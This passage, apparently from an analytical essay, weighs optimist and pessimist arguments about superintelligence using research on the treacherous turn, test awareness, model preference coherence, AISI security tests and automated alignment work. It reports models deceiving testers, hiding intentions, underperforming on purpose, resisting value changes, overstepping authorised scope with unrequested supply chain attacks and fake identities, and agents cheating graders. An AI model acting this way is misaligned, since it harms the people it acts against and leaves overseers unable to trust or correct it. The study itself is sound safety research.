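These figures are generous, because they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely productive too. They are also uncertain, because the evidence on how strong the bottlenecks are comes from teams of people, and machines might be different. But they show that infinite intelligence may be worth less than the ability to do a wider range of jobs. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in developing drugs.

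Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up, so on these assumptions machines would have to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers now do. He assumes they will, since the AI he describes designs the experiments and runs them through robots or human assistants. But if the AI only tells an assistant which cells to grow, a person is still growing them, so much depends on how quickly robots become able to do laboratory work.

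Clinical trials are another obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need a huge number of patients to see any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his prediction. But in a pandemic, many volunteers are exposed to the virus within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease can't show that the drug works until enough time has passed for some participants to have become ill without it.

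His boldest prediction is that the human lifespan would double to about 150 years. No trial could show within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150, so he says researchers would need reliable signs of ageing that they could measure much sooner. They would still have to trust that changing those signs made people live longer. He also predicts that cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, but wouldn't be surprised if some rare cancers persisted. These advances would do a remarkable amount of good, but considerably less than the cure for every disease in the optimist's story.

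### Repairing the climate

Global Policy Journal's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* includes climate change among the problems that superintelligence could help with. Chaos prevents anyone from forecasting the weather on a particular day in 2050, but it is a smaller obstacle to predicting climate, because climate is an average over many days and averages can be much easier to predict.

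The laws of physics don't rule out repairing the climate either. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy, whatever machine does it. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so removing it all would take at least about 5,000 terawatt-hours, or about a sixth of the electricity the world now generates. Today's machines use many times more energy than this minimum. A superintelligence might get much closer to it, but someone would still have to build and pay for the machines and power stations.

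People would also have to agree to it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* says that American healthcare lacks political will rather than ideas, and the same may be true of climate change.

An optimist could say that a superintelligence would be persuasive enough to supply the political will, but the more it manipulated or forced people to agree, the less it would resemble the AI in the story, which leaves people in charge. Amodei lists laws and people's habits as limits because an AI with good values would respect them. A dangerous AI would ignore them if it could, so some limits would slow down a helpful AI without protecting us from a harmful one. Causing harm may also take fewer tests, because a weapon doesn't have to be safe for nearly everyone, as a new medicine does.

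### Which limits would protect people

Chaos, the laws of physics and the limits of logic prevent any superintelligence from being omnipotent, but they limit people too, so they don't show that people could resist one. If an AI can predict 12 bounces of a ball and its opponent can predict only three, the AI has a large advantage, even though neither can predict 20.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that unpredictability would reduce a superintelligence's advantage over people. According to AI Impacts, they cite evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed predictions fail and leaders rely on rules of thumb. People using narrower AI systems might then be able to compete with a superintelligence.

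AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence, which would explain the Swedish figures. Finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and a superintelligence could be better at it. People are also bad at many predictable tasks, such as finding the faults in a long computer program. The argument may show that the gap is smaller than pessimists expect, but not that it is close to zero.

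A limit prevents a decisive advantage only if it holds back the AI more than it holds back people. The need for laboratories, factories and electricity does this for as long as people control them. Slow growth in intelligence would also help, because people could study each system before a much stronger one arrived. The AI would also have less of an advantage in a contest where extra skill soon stops mattering, or where it starts too far behind to catch up.

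None of these limits is as firm as the one on pinball. People may hand over the factories to AI because it runs them better, and an AI that needed two years of experiments might be allowed to run them if its makers thought it was working on a cure. The delay would protect people only if they used the time to find out what the AI was trying to do.

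## What the behaviour of AI systems can show

The obvious way to find out what an AI is trying to do is to watch it. Its makers could keep it in a closed environment, often called a box, give it thousands of realistic tasks, and release it only if it did nothing harmful. This seems reasonable, since engineers test bridges and doctors test medicines.

Bostrom thinks that an AI with harmful goals could get through such tests by behaving well. In the scenario he calls the treacherous turn, the AI realises that its makers will release it only if it seems friendly, so it acts that way until nobody can stop it. It might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm. It might even encourage its makers to destroy it, if it expected them to build a similar AI with much the same goal. In each case, the testers might see the same behaviour from a safe AI.

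### Reasons beyond our grasp

In 2015, Danaher compared this argument with one from theology. Many people doubt that God exists because the world contains suffering that seems to serve no purpose. In an example from the philosopher William Rowe, a deer suffers in a forest fire with no one around to see it. A good and all-powerful God would allow this only if some greater good required it, and none seems to. *Sceptical theists* reply that we can't infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless to us. They argue that God knows vastly more than we do, so he may have reasons we could never grasp.

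Bostrom argues that an AI's apparent goodness is no evidence that its goals are good, because it may have long-term plans that we can't see. Sceptical theists reason similarly when they argue that apparent evil is no evidence against God's goodness.

Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. They argue that a sceptical theist who finds an injured child in the woods should wonder whether to help, since for all he knows the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. He also has little reason to trust scripture, because God might have unknown reasons for lying. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could have similar consequences, though only for our beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one might already be doing so. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.

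He draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd. David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow, and we sensibly ignore this when we make plans. If no amount of good behaviour can count in an AI's favour, Bostrom is applying Hume's scepticism to AI alone. We should then drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and carry on with cautious testing, which has worked well so far. AI could still be dangerous, but we wouldn't have to worry about every deception we can imagine.

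The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and should be more frightened than he is. If nobody can distinguish a safe AI from one that is pretending to be safe, we should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already pretending. We couldn't use the benefits of the research to defend it, since they might be part of the AI's plan. Danaher adds that scepticism is easier to justify about an AI than about God. If God made everything, then everything we see is some evidence of his intentions, but testers would see only how the AI behaves in an artificial environment.

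Danaher asks people on both sides to say whether deception must be probable, or merely possible, to undermine the evidence from tests. The conclusion we should draw depends on this modal standard. If possibility is enough, deception always undermines the evidence, but if deception must be probable, someone has to show that it is.

The comparison with Hume is less damaging to Bostrom's argument than it looks, because the sun doesn't know we are watching it. An employee on probation is a better comparison. His good conduct is some evidence that he is honest, but weaker evidence than if he thought nobody would check.

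Danaher later gave up part of his argument in a summary on the website of the IEET, a think tank concerned with new technology. He accepted the writer Kaj Sotala's objection that we could be fairly confident no existing AI was secretly plotting, because we know a lot about how such systems work. Danaher presents this as a small concession, but it shows that testers can have evidence besides behaviour. It is harder to be confident about a large language model than it was about Watson, because a large language model can discuss deception at length and nobody fully understands its inner workings.

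### Not intelligent enough yet

An optimist can protect his view from evidence in much the same way. Suppose he believes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good, and then an AI lies to its testers. He can say that the AI wasn't intelligent enough, and if a more capable successor also lies, he can say the same of it.

Loosemore's objection that a superintelligence wouldn't put everyone on a dopamine drip is a fair criticism of a self-contradictory story. But if misbehaving is enough to show that an AI isn't superintelligent, nothing an AI does could be evidence against the optimist's view.

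Both sides use an imagined future AI to explain away the behaviour of real ones. Pessimists discount good behaviour because they think a cleverer AI would fake it. They at least offer a mechanism, since an AI with a harmful goal would gain by hiding it. Optimists discount bad behaviour because they think a cleverer AI would know better, but they need a similar explanation, such as what an AI comes to understand at some higher level of ability and why this would change its conduct.

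### How much a clean record can tell us

Good behaviour is evidence of good goals to the extent that an AI with bad goals would have behaved differently. Let $G$ mean that the AI's goals are good, $B$ that they are bad, and $E$ that it passes every test. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(B)}$$

If every AI with good goals passes a test, the test is useless only if every AI with bad goals passes too. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 100 AIs have good goals and all 50 pass. If 45 of the 50 bad ones fail, 55 AIs pass and 9 per cent of those are bad. If only 5 of the bad ones fail, 95 pass and 47 per cent of those are bad, which is still lower than the 50 per cent before testing.

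Both of Danaher's conclusions assume that the treacherous turn makes testing useless, or nearly so. But Bostrom can say that a bad AI is more likely to pass tests as it becomes more capable, without saying that every bad AI passes. We then have to find out how likely an AI with bad goals would be to pass, rather than ignore the problem or suspect every well-behaved AI.

To pass tests by deceit, a superintelligence would need to recognise them and have a goal stable enough to be worth hiding. Researchers can now measure something close to both in existing models. They can also check whether more capable models show more restraint, as the optimists expect.

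### Recognising a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

The finding makes good test results less reassuring, because an AI that recognises tests is more likely to pass them whatever its goals are. A model might also recognise a test without showing it, and researchers can't count those cases. But the finding doesn't show that the model had bad goals, since a model may recognise a test and still answer honestly, as a student might in a mock exam.

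One partial solution is to read the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a person or another AI can check it for signs of deceit. Bostrom expected a clever enough AI to realise that people might be monitoring its thoughts and to adjust them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It hopes to keep this kind of monitoring useful, but says in its safety overview of the model that its findings also show why it is important to develop other ways to audit a model.

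We can't learn from a single training run how good a superintelligence would be at recognising tests. But if it exceeded us in virtually every domain, we should expect it to be better at spotting tests than we were at disguising them. A clean test record would then be weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about present models, unless we could check its goals without having to fool it.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

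Pessimists usually imagine an AI that pursues one goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail in a consistent way. They divided each model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose we repeatedly weigh a 500-gram bag of flour on two scales. The first always shows 550 grams, so all of its error comes from bias. The second shows 450 grams half the time and 550 grams the other half, so its average is right and all of its error comes from variance. The average squared error is the same for both. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

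Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 responses per question from each model. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

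Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target before they learned to move towards it consistently.

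Hägele and colleagues conclude that when very capable AIs fail at difficult tasks, the results will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the pessimists, but there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily.

Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has 20 units of squared bias and 20 of variance, and a large one has 3 and 7. Incoherence rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but the large model's behaviour varies much less. Also, a consistent mistake in a science test isn't a goal. Someone who confuses mass with weight will keep making the same mistake without trying to achieve anything by it.

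Hägele and colleagues mention another limit. They think that the models' training in these tasks rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that if developers rewarded the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improved, because a more capable model would more reliably do what its training had rewarded. Many pessimists fear something similar.

Newer models can also pursue a goal for much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models the goal of taking control of part of a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run that they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, during which it formed hypotheses, designed experiments and repaired its own tools. It couldn't have done this if its mistakes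 had simply accumulated. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models still pursued one goal for many hours, but AISI had given them that goal, so the test doesn't show that they had long-term goals of their own.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals in models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models many pairs of these descriptions and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

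They treated each outcome $x$ as having an average value $v_x$ for the model, with some random variation around it, whose variance is $s_x^2$. The chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(\text{model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_x - v_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the difference in value into a probability. If the two outcomes have the same average value, the chance is 50 per cent. If $x$ is worth one unit more and each variance is a half, it is about 84 per cent. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model answers as if it had a single ranking of all the outcomes.

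The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and larger models contradicted themselves less often. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

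Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' answers were also less favourable to having their preferences reversed in future, which looks like an early form of goal integrity. More encouragingly, larger models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force, though a few capable models were exceptions.

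These results are evidence against the claim that language models only repeat scattered opinions from their training. But a model can have consistent preferences without pursuing a goal, just as a woman could rank every city in Europe by its beauty without planning to visit any of them. Mazeika and colleagues say that their findings don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. The models' preference against such changes might come from human writing, since most people would be unhappy to hear that their deepest values were going to be reversed.

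*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, although they seem to disagree about whether capability brings coherence. A person can have settled views about what matters in life and still act on them erratically. A dangerous superintelligence would need both a stable ranking of outcomes and the ability to act on it steadily. The evidence suggests that larger models are moving towards a stable ranking, and AISI's test suggests that newer ones have become better at acting steadily. Neither trend shows which outcomes a superintelligence would rank highest.

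### Does restraint grow with ability?

Simulations that AISI published in September 2026 seem to show more capable models overstepping their instructions more often, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence brought restraint. AISI gave OpenAI's models a security exercise with simulated targets and limits on what they could attack. It then counted how often they completed a *supply chain attack*, which means putting harmful code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did it in 29.2 per cent of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

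Other tests suggest a different ranking of the models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work.

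| Model | Took control of AISI's simulated network | Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulations | Went beyond its target in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No result given | 0 per cent | No result given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In no run | 6.3 per cent | 48 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | In every completed run | 29.2 per cent | 0 per cent |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly the more capable attacker, but whether it was more restrained than GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the test. This may be because developers train a model to behave well in the situations they have thought of, and that training doesn't fully carry over to others. If so, a single figure can't measure how restrained a model is.

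The 29.2 per cent also partly measures skill, since a weaker model might try to attack just as often but fail more. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also took more of the steps involved, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers. The safeguards that normally block this behaviour were off, so the figure isn't an estimate of what the public version would do.

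AISI thinks the main weakness of its results is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have made the figure too high or too low. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might do harmful things that it wouldn't do to real people.

GPT-6 Astra was more careful than the two older models in that it often requested permission before attacking, which they never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

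Clearer instructions seem to reduce misconduct a great deal. The software company MindStudio reports that in simulated security tests GPT-6 Astra went beyond what it was allowed to do in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) after researchers made the rules more explicit. It isn't clear how these runs relate to those behind the 29.2 per cent figure, but the drop suggests that much of the misconduct came from interpreting vague rules too loosely rather than from a fixed goal of breaking them.

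Real incidents are harder to interpret because nobody designed them as experiments. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, with live access to the internet. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, there were 19 cases in which agents took unauthorised action on the real internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It is unclear how far the model in the most serious case recognised that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible cause.

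OpenAI has treated this kind of behaviour as a reason to hold a model back. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

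All this is evidence against the idea that restraint comes automatically with each increase in ability. Optimists can still say that it will come later, but they have to explain why. For example, if they think moral insight would change what an AI wants, they have to explain why GPT-6 Astra's considerable understanding of people didn't change what it wanted.

The same evidence only partly supports the pessimists' arguments. These models overstepped their limits to finish tasks that people had given them. That fits the claim that almost any goal can give an agent a reason to use forbidden means, but none of the models was trying to disempower humanity. They also misbehaved where testers could see them, which an AI planning a treacherous turn would avoid.

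A pessimist can reply that tests catch only the AIs that are bad at deceiving. If companies hold back every model that fails a test, the models they release will be either safe or good at hiding that they aren't. In the example with 100 AIs, tests that caught 45 of the 50 bad ones would make a released AI much more likely to be safe, but the five that got through would be the best deceivers. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test as proof of safety, though it isn't evidence that any model released so far is deceptive.

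### Training models to behave better

Pessimists also claim that developers have very little control over what an AI will want. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined the narrower question of whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. These included deception, power seeking, flattery, and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the way people measure success instead of doing what those people want.

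For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, training it for about half an hour each time. A separate program scored the results on three to five tests of the misbehaviour. It combined the scores so that a method got zero unless it improved the results on every test, and it rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

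The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the agents had only taught the models to pass particular tests. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents did better than the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

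In some of the runs on flattery, the agents reduced the fault but didn't remove it, closing less than a third of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few had tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating by models in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

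This research gives more support to people who expect engineers to make AI safe than to optimists in the sense used here. The models improved because the agents trained them to behave better, not because they became more intelligent. The research also weakens the pessimists' claim about control, at least for faults that people can already describe and measure.

The case closest to a superintelligence was an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the new version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If each generation of AI could do this for the next, people might not have to understand a superintelligence well enough to train it themselves. But the gap in capability in this trial was small, and each model in a longer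 chain would depend on the honesty of the one before.

Chen and colleagues warn that an AI research agent more determined to get high scores could tamper with the scoring. They add that their agents can't work on a fault that nobody has a test for, and that some faults may appear only after days of independent work. The treacherous turn is especially hard to test for, because an AI planning one would get a perfect score until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

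## What consistency requires of each side

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so pessimists and optimists both have to reason about it from weaker systems and general principles. That gives them plenty of room to assume whatever suits the conclusion. Six rules would give them less:

1. Use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout.
2. Assume one capability level for the whole argument, and hold the defenders and other AIs to the same stage of progress.
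3. Give a reason for whatever is supposed to fix an AI's goals or change them.
4. Apply the same limits to harms and to benefits.
5. Conclude that something could happen, would happen or is likely only if the argument supports that much.
6. Say beforehand what evidence would count against the view.

The rule about meaning comes from Müller and Cannon, and the rule about "could", "would" and "likely" comes from Danaher's question about modal standards. The rule about evidence comes from Barnett and colleagues, who complain that the pessimists' theory can explain anything. The other three rules are new proposals.

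### Applying the rules

If a pessimist defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, then an AI more intelligent than us would defeat us almost by definition, and the pessimist would have shown nothing about real machines. Carlsmith (2021) avoids this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by using "more intelligent than humans" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He then has to argue separately that these abilities bring power. An optimist who counts good judgement as part of intelligence can't treat AI's rising scores in mathematics as a sign that this kind of intelligence is coming, because a mathematics test doesn't measure judgement.

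Carlsmith notes that an AI's success in seizing power would depend on its opposition as well as its own ability, and that people may by then have AI systems to help them detect and resist attacks. So a pessimist can't assume that an AI attacking in 2040 would face only today's defences. But an optimist can't assume that the defending AIs are trustworthy, since they may come from the same companies and the same kind of training as the attacker. Carlsmith considers a future where nearly all the most capable AIs seek power in ways that nobody intended. People would then be in trouble even if the AIs were rivals, just as chimpanzees are at our mercy although no single human rules the world.

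People who predict what an AI will want should explain what would make it want that. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) offers one explanation on the pessimists' side. It argues that companies want AI workers that will promote their success, and companies are often in conflict, so developers will build AIs whose goals conflict with those of some humans. This is better than counting possible goals because it concerns how people actually make AI. But the explanation is incomplete, since an AI that is loyal to one company isn't hostile to everyone.

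An optimist who expects an AI's goals to improve as it learns more also needs to explain why, and the explanation should cover Carlsmith's example of an AI built to try to lose at chess. Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence would lead the AI to see that winning is objectively right or that it should give up chess and reduce poverty.

We can also ask whether an explanation would prove too much. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, notes that one of its arguments seems to apply to corporations too, and asks why they aren't an existential risk. Carlsmith says that corporations can do much more than individuals in some respects, but are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values. A pessimist who gives this answer has to show that human values wouldn't guide AIs in the same way.

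The rule about limits affects how each side weighs delay. Pessimists who say that a hostile superintelligence could invent molecular machines within days, without experiments, should allow that a friendly one could develop new medicines nearly as fast. Delaying AI would then lead to more deaths. Optimists who say that a hostile AI would need years of laboratory work, which would give people time to stop it, should expect a helpful AI to need years as well. Either side can claim an exception if it gives a reason, such as that a weapon may need fewer tests than a medicine.

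Intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if orthogonality is true, a point Carlsmith first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers. So a pessimist who relies on orthogonality alone can conclude only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. An optimist who has shown only that more intelligent AIs tend to have better goals can conclude that good goals are more likely, but not that any particular AI will have them.

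Barnett and colleagues ask pessimists for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Carlsmith does make one. If it is hard to build AIs that don't seek power, he expects "warning shots", in which fairly weak AIs lie, break out of closed environments or take resources without permission. But he also expects fewer warnings as AIs get better at judging what people will detect. A pessimist who accepts both points should say beforehand at what level of AI ability he expects the warnings to stop. Otherwise he can count both good and bad behaviour in his favour. An optimist should likewise name a level at which he expects restraint to appear, and accept that he was probably wrong if it doesn't.

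### What happens when an argument mixes levels

Some invented numbers show how much the rule about capability matters. Suppose an AI with low capability has a 0.1 chance of being able to overpower its defenders and a 0.5 chance of having bad goals. An AI with high capability has a 0.9 chance of being able to overpower them, but only a 0.2 chance of having bad goals, perhaps because it understands people better. Suppose also that a catastrophe happens if the AI has both the power and the bad goals, and that at each level neither affects the chance of the other. We can then multiply the two chances:

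| Level assumed for power | Level assumed for goals | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| High | High | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| High | Low | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Low | High | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

Only the first two rows describe an AI at a single level of capability. A pessimist who arrives at 0.45 has combined the power of the more capable AI with the goals of the less capable one, and an optimist who arrives at 0.02 has done the reverse.

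Under consistent assumptions, the more capable AI has better goals but is still over three times as dangerous as the weaker one, because its power has grown much more than its goals have improved. To be no more dangerous than the weaker AI, it would need a chance of bad goals of about 0.056 or less.

The pessimist may also be able to defend his 0.45. That figure is a mistake only if goals improve with capability, as the example assumes. If they don't, the more capable AI also has a 0.5 chance of bad goals, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.45. This view is consistent, but it relies on a strong form of orthogonality, the claim that greater capability doesn't make good goals more likely. The pessimist has to argue for that claim, and the optimist has to argue that greater capability lowers the chance of bad goals from 0.5 to 0.2.

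Both sides also need to check that the 0.9 is the AI's chance against the defenders of its own time. If those defenders had good AI systems that cut the chance to 0.4, the risk would be 0.08 if goals improve with capability and 0.2 if they don't.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AIs will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The AIs he has in mind must be better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. They don't have to be superintelligent, and he doesn't assume that they would improve very suddenly or that one of them would take over alone.

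He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at an affordable cost | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
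| Some of them do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This goes on until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

An existential catastrophe, roughly, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith multiplies the six probabilities:

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

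Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, which makes it harder to combine the power of one AI with the goals of another. Carlsmith also gives reasons that people can dispute. He expects developers to have trouble controlling an AI's goals because they select systems for their behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems are aiming at. But he thinks testing would reveal many problems, and that fifty years is a long time to work on them. He also says a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from disempowering everyone.

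An optimist can therefore say exactly where he disagrees. If he gives the third premise 10 per cent instead of 40 and keeps the other estimates, the total falls to about 1.3 per cent. If he thinks powerful AIs would discover what is right and act on it, he might also reject the last premise, since losing power to such AIs might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this hope but thinks that a goal being right is a bad reason to expect AIs to adopt it.

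The 5 per cent is much less precise than it looks. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He says his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10. He also says most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may influence him in ways that are hard to correct.

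Dividing an argument into steps can also distort the final estimate. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent could give a six-premise argument no more than 53 per cent, however good it was. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and still got about 5 per cent, but he was already used to thinking in terms of six, so the second estimate isn't very independent of the first.

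### Asking how humanity would survive

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often criticise stories about how it might destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues ask them to explain how we would survive. They think there are four main possibilities:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building an AI powerful enough to destroy us.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
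- *Alignment*: powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us.
- *Oversight*: some powerful AIs would destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable them.

They compare these to four slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Disaster gets through only if all four fail. We therefore estimate the chance that each would fail if the earlier ones had failed, and multiply the four results. If each possibility has a 50 per cent chance of saving us, the risk of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is one in 10,000, and if each has only a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. (Cappelen and colleagues say that someone who believes the 90 per cent figures thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than someone who believes the 10 per cent figures. That is actually the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ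 by a factor of about three.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Suppose we are 80 per cent sure that scientific obstacles or a ban will stop powerful AIs from being built. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, we must be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would save us if they were built anyway. It is fair to ask this of anyone who says we will be safe, because they are making a prediction too. An optimist in the sense used here would put most of his confidence in alignment and would have to explain why intelligence would bring it about.

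But the answer depends heavily on how many possibilities we list. Someone who has no idea how likely the possibilities are, and gives each a 50 per cent chance, gets a risk of 25 per cent with two possibilities and 1.6 per cent with six. Cappelen and colleagues say we could add "other survival stories" to the list, but they leave that calculation to others.

Their argument also assumes different levels of AI capability in different places. On scientific obstacles, they argue, like Karnofsky, that millions of human-level AIs could be dangerous enough, which makes a technical plateau seem less likely to protect us. But when they discuss oversight, they say that arbitrarily powerful AIs need arbitrarily reliable safeguards, which makes oversight seem nearly hopeless.

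They could reply that they are asking whether we will survive for a few thousand years, and that human-level AIs might become far more powerful in that time. They do suggest that AIs could keep improving other AIs. But they would then need to show that the improvement would continue far beyond the human level, and the danger from millions of human-level AIs is not evidence that it would.

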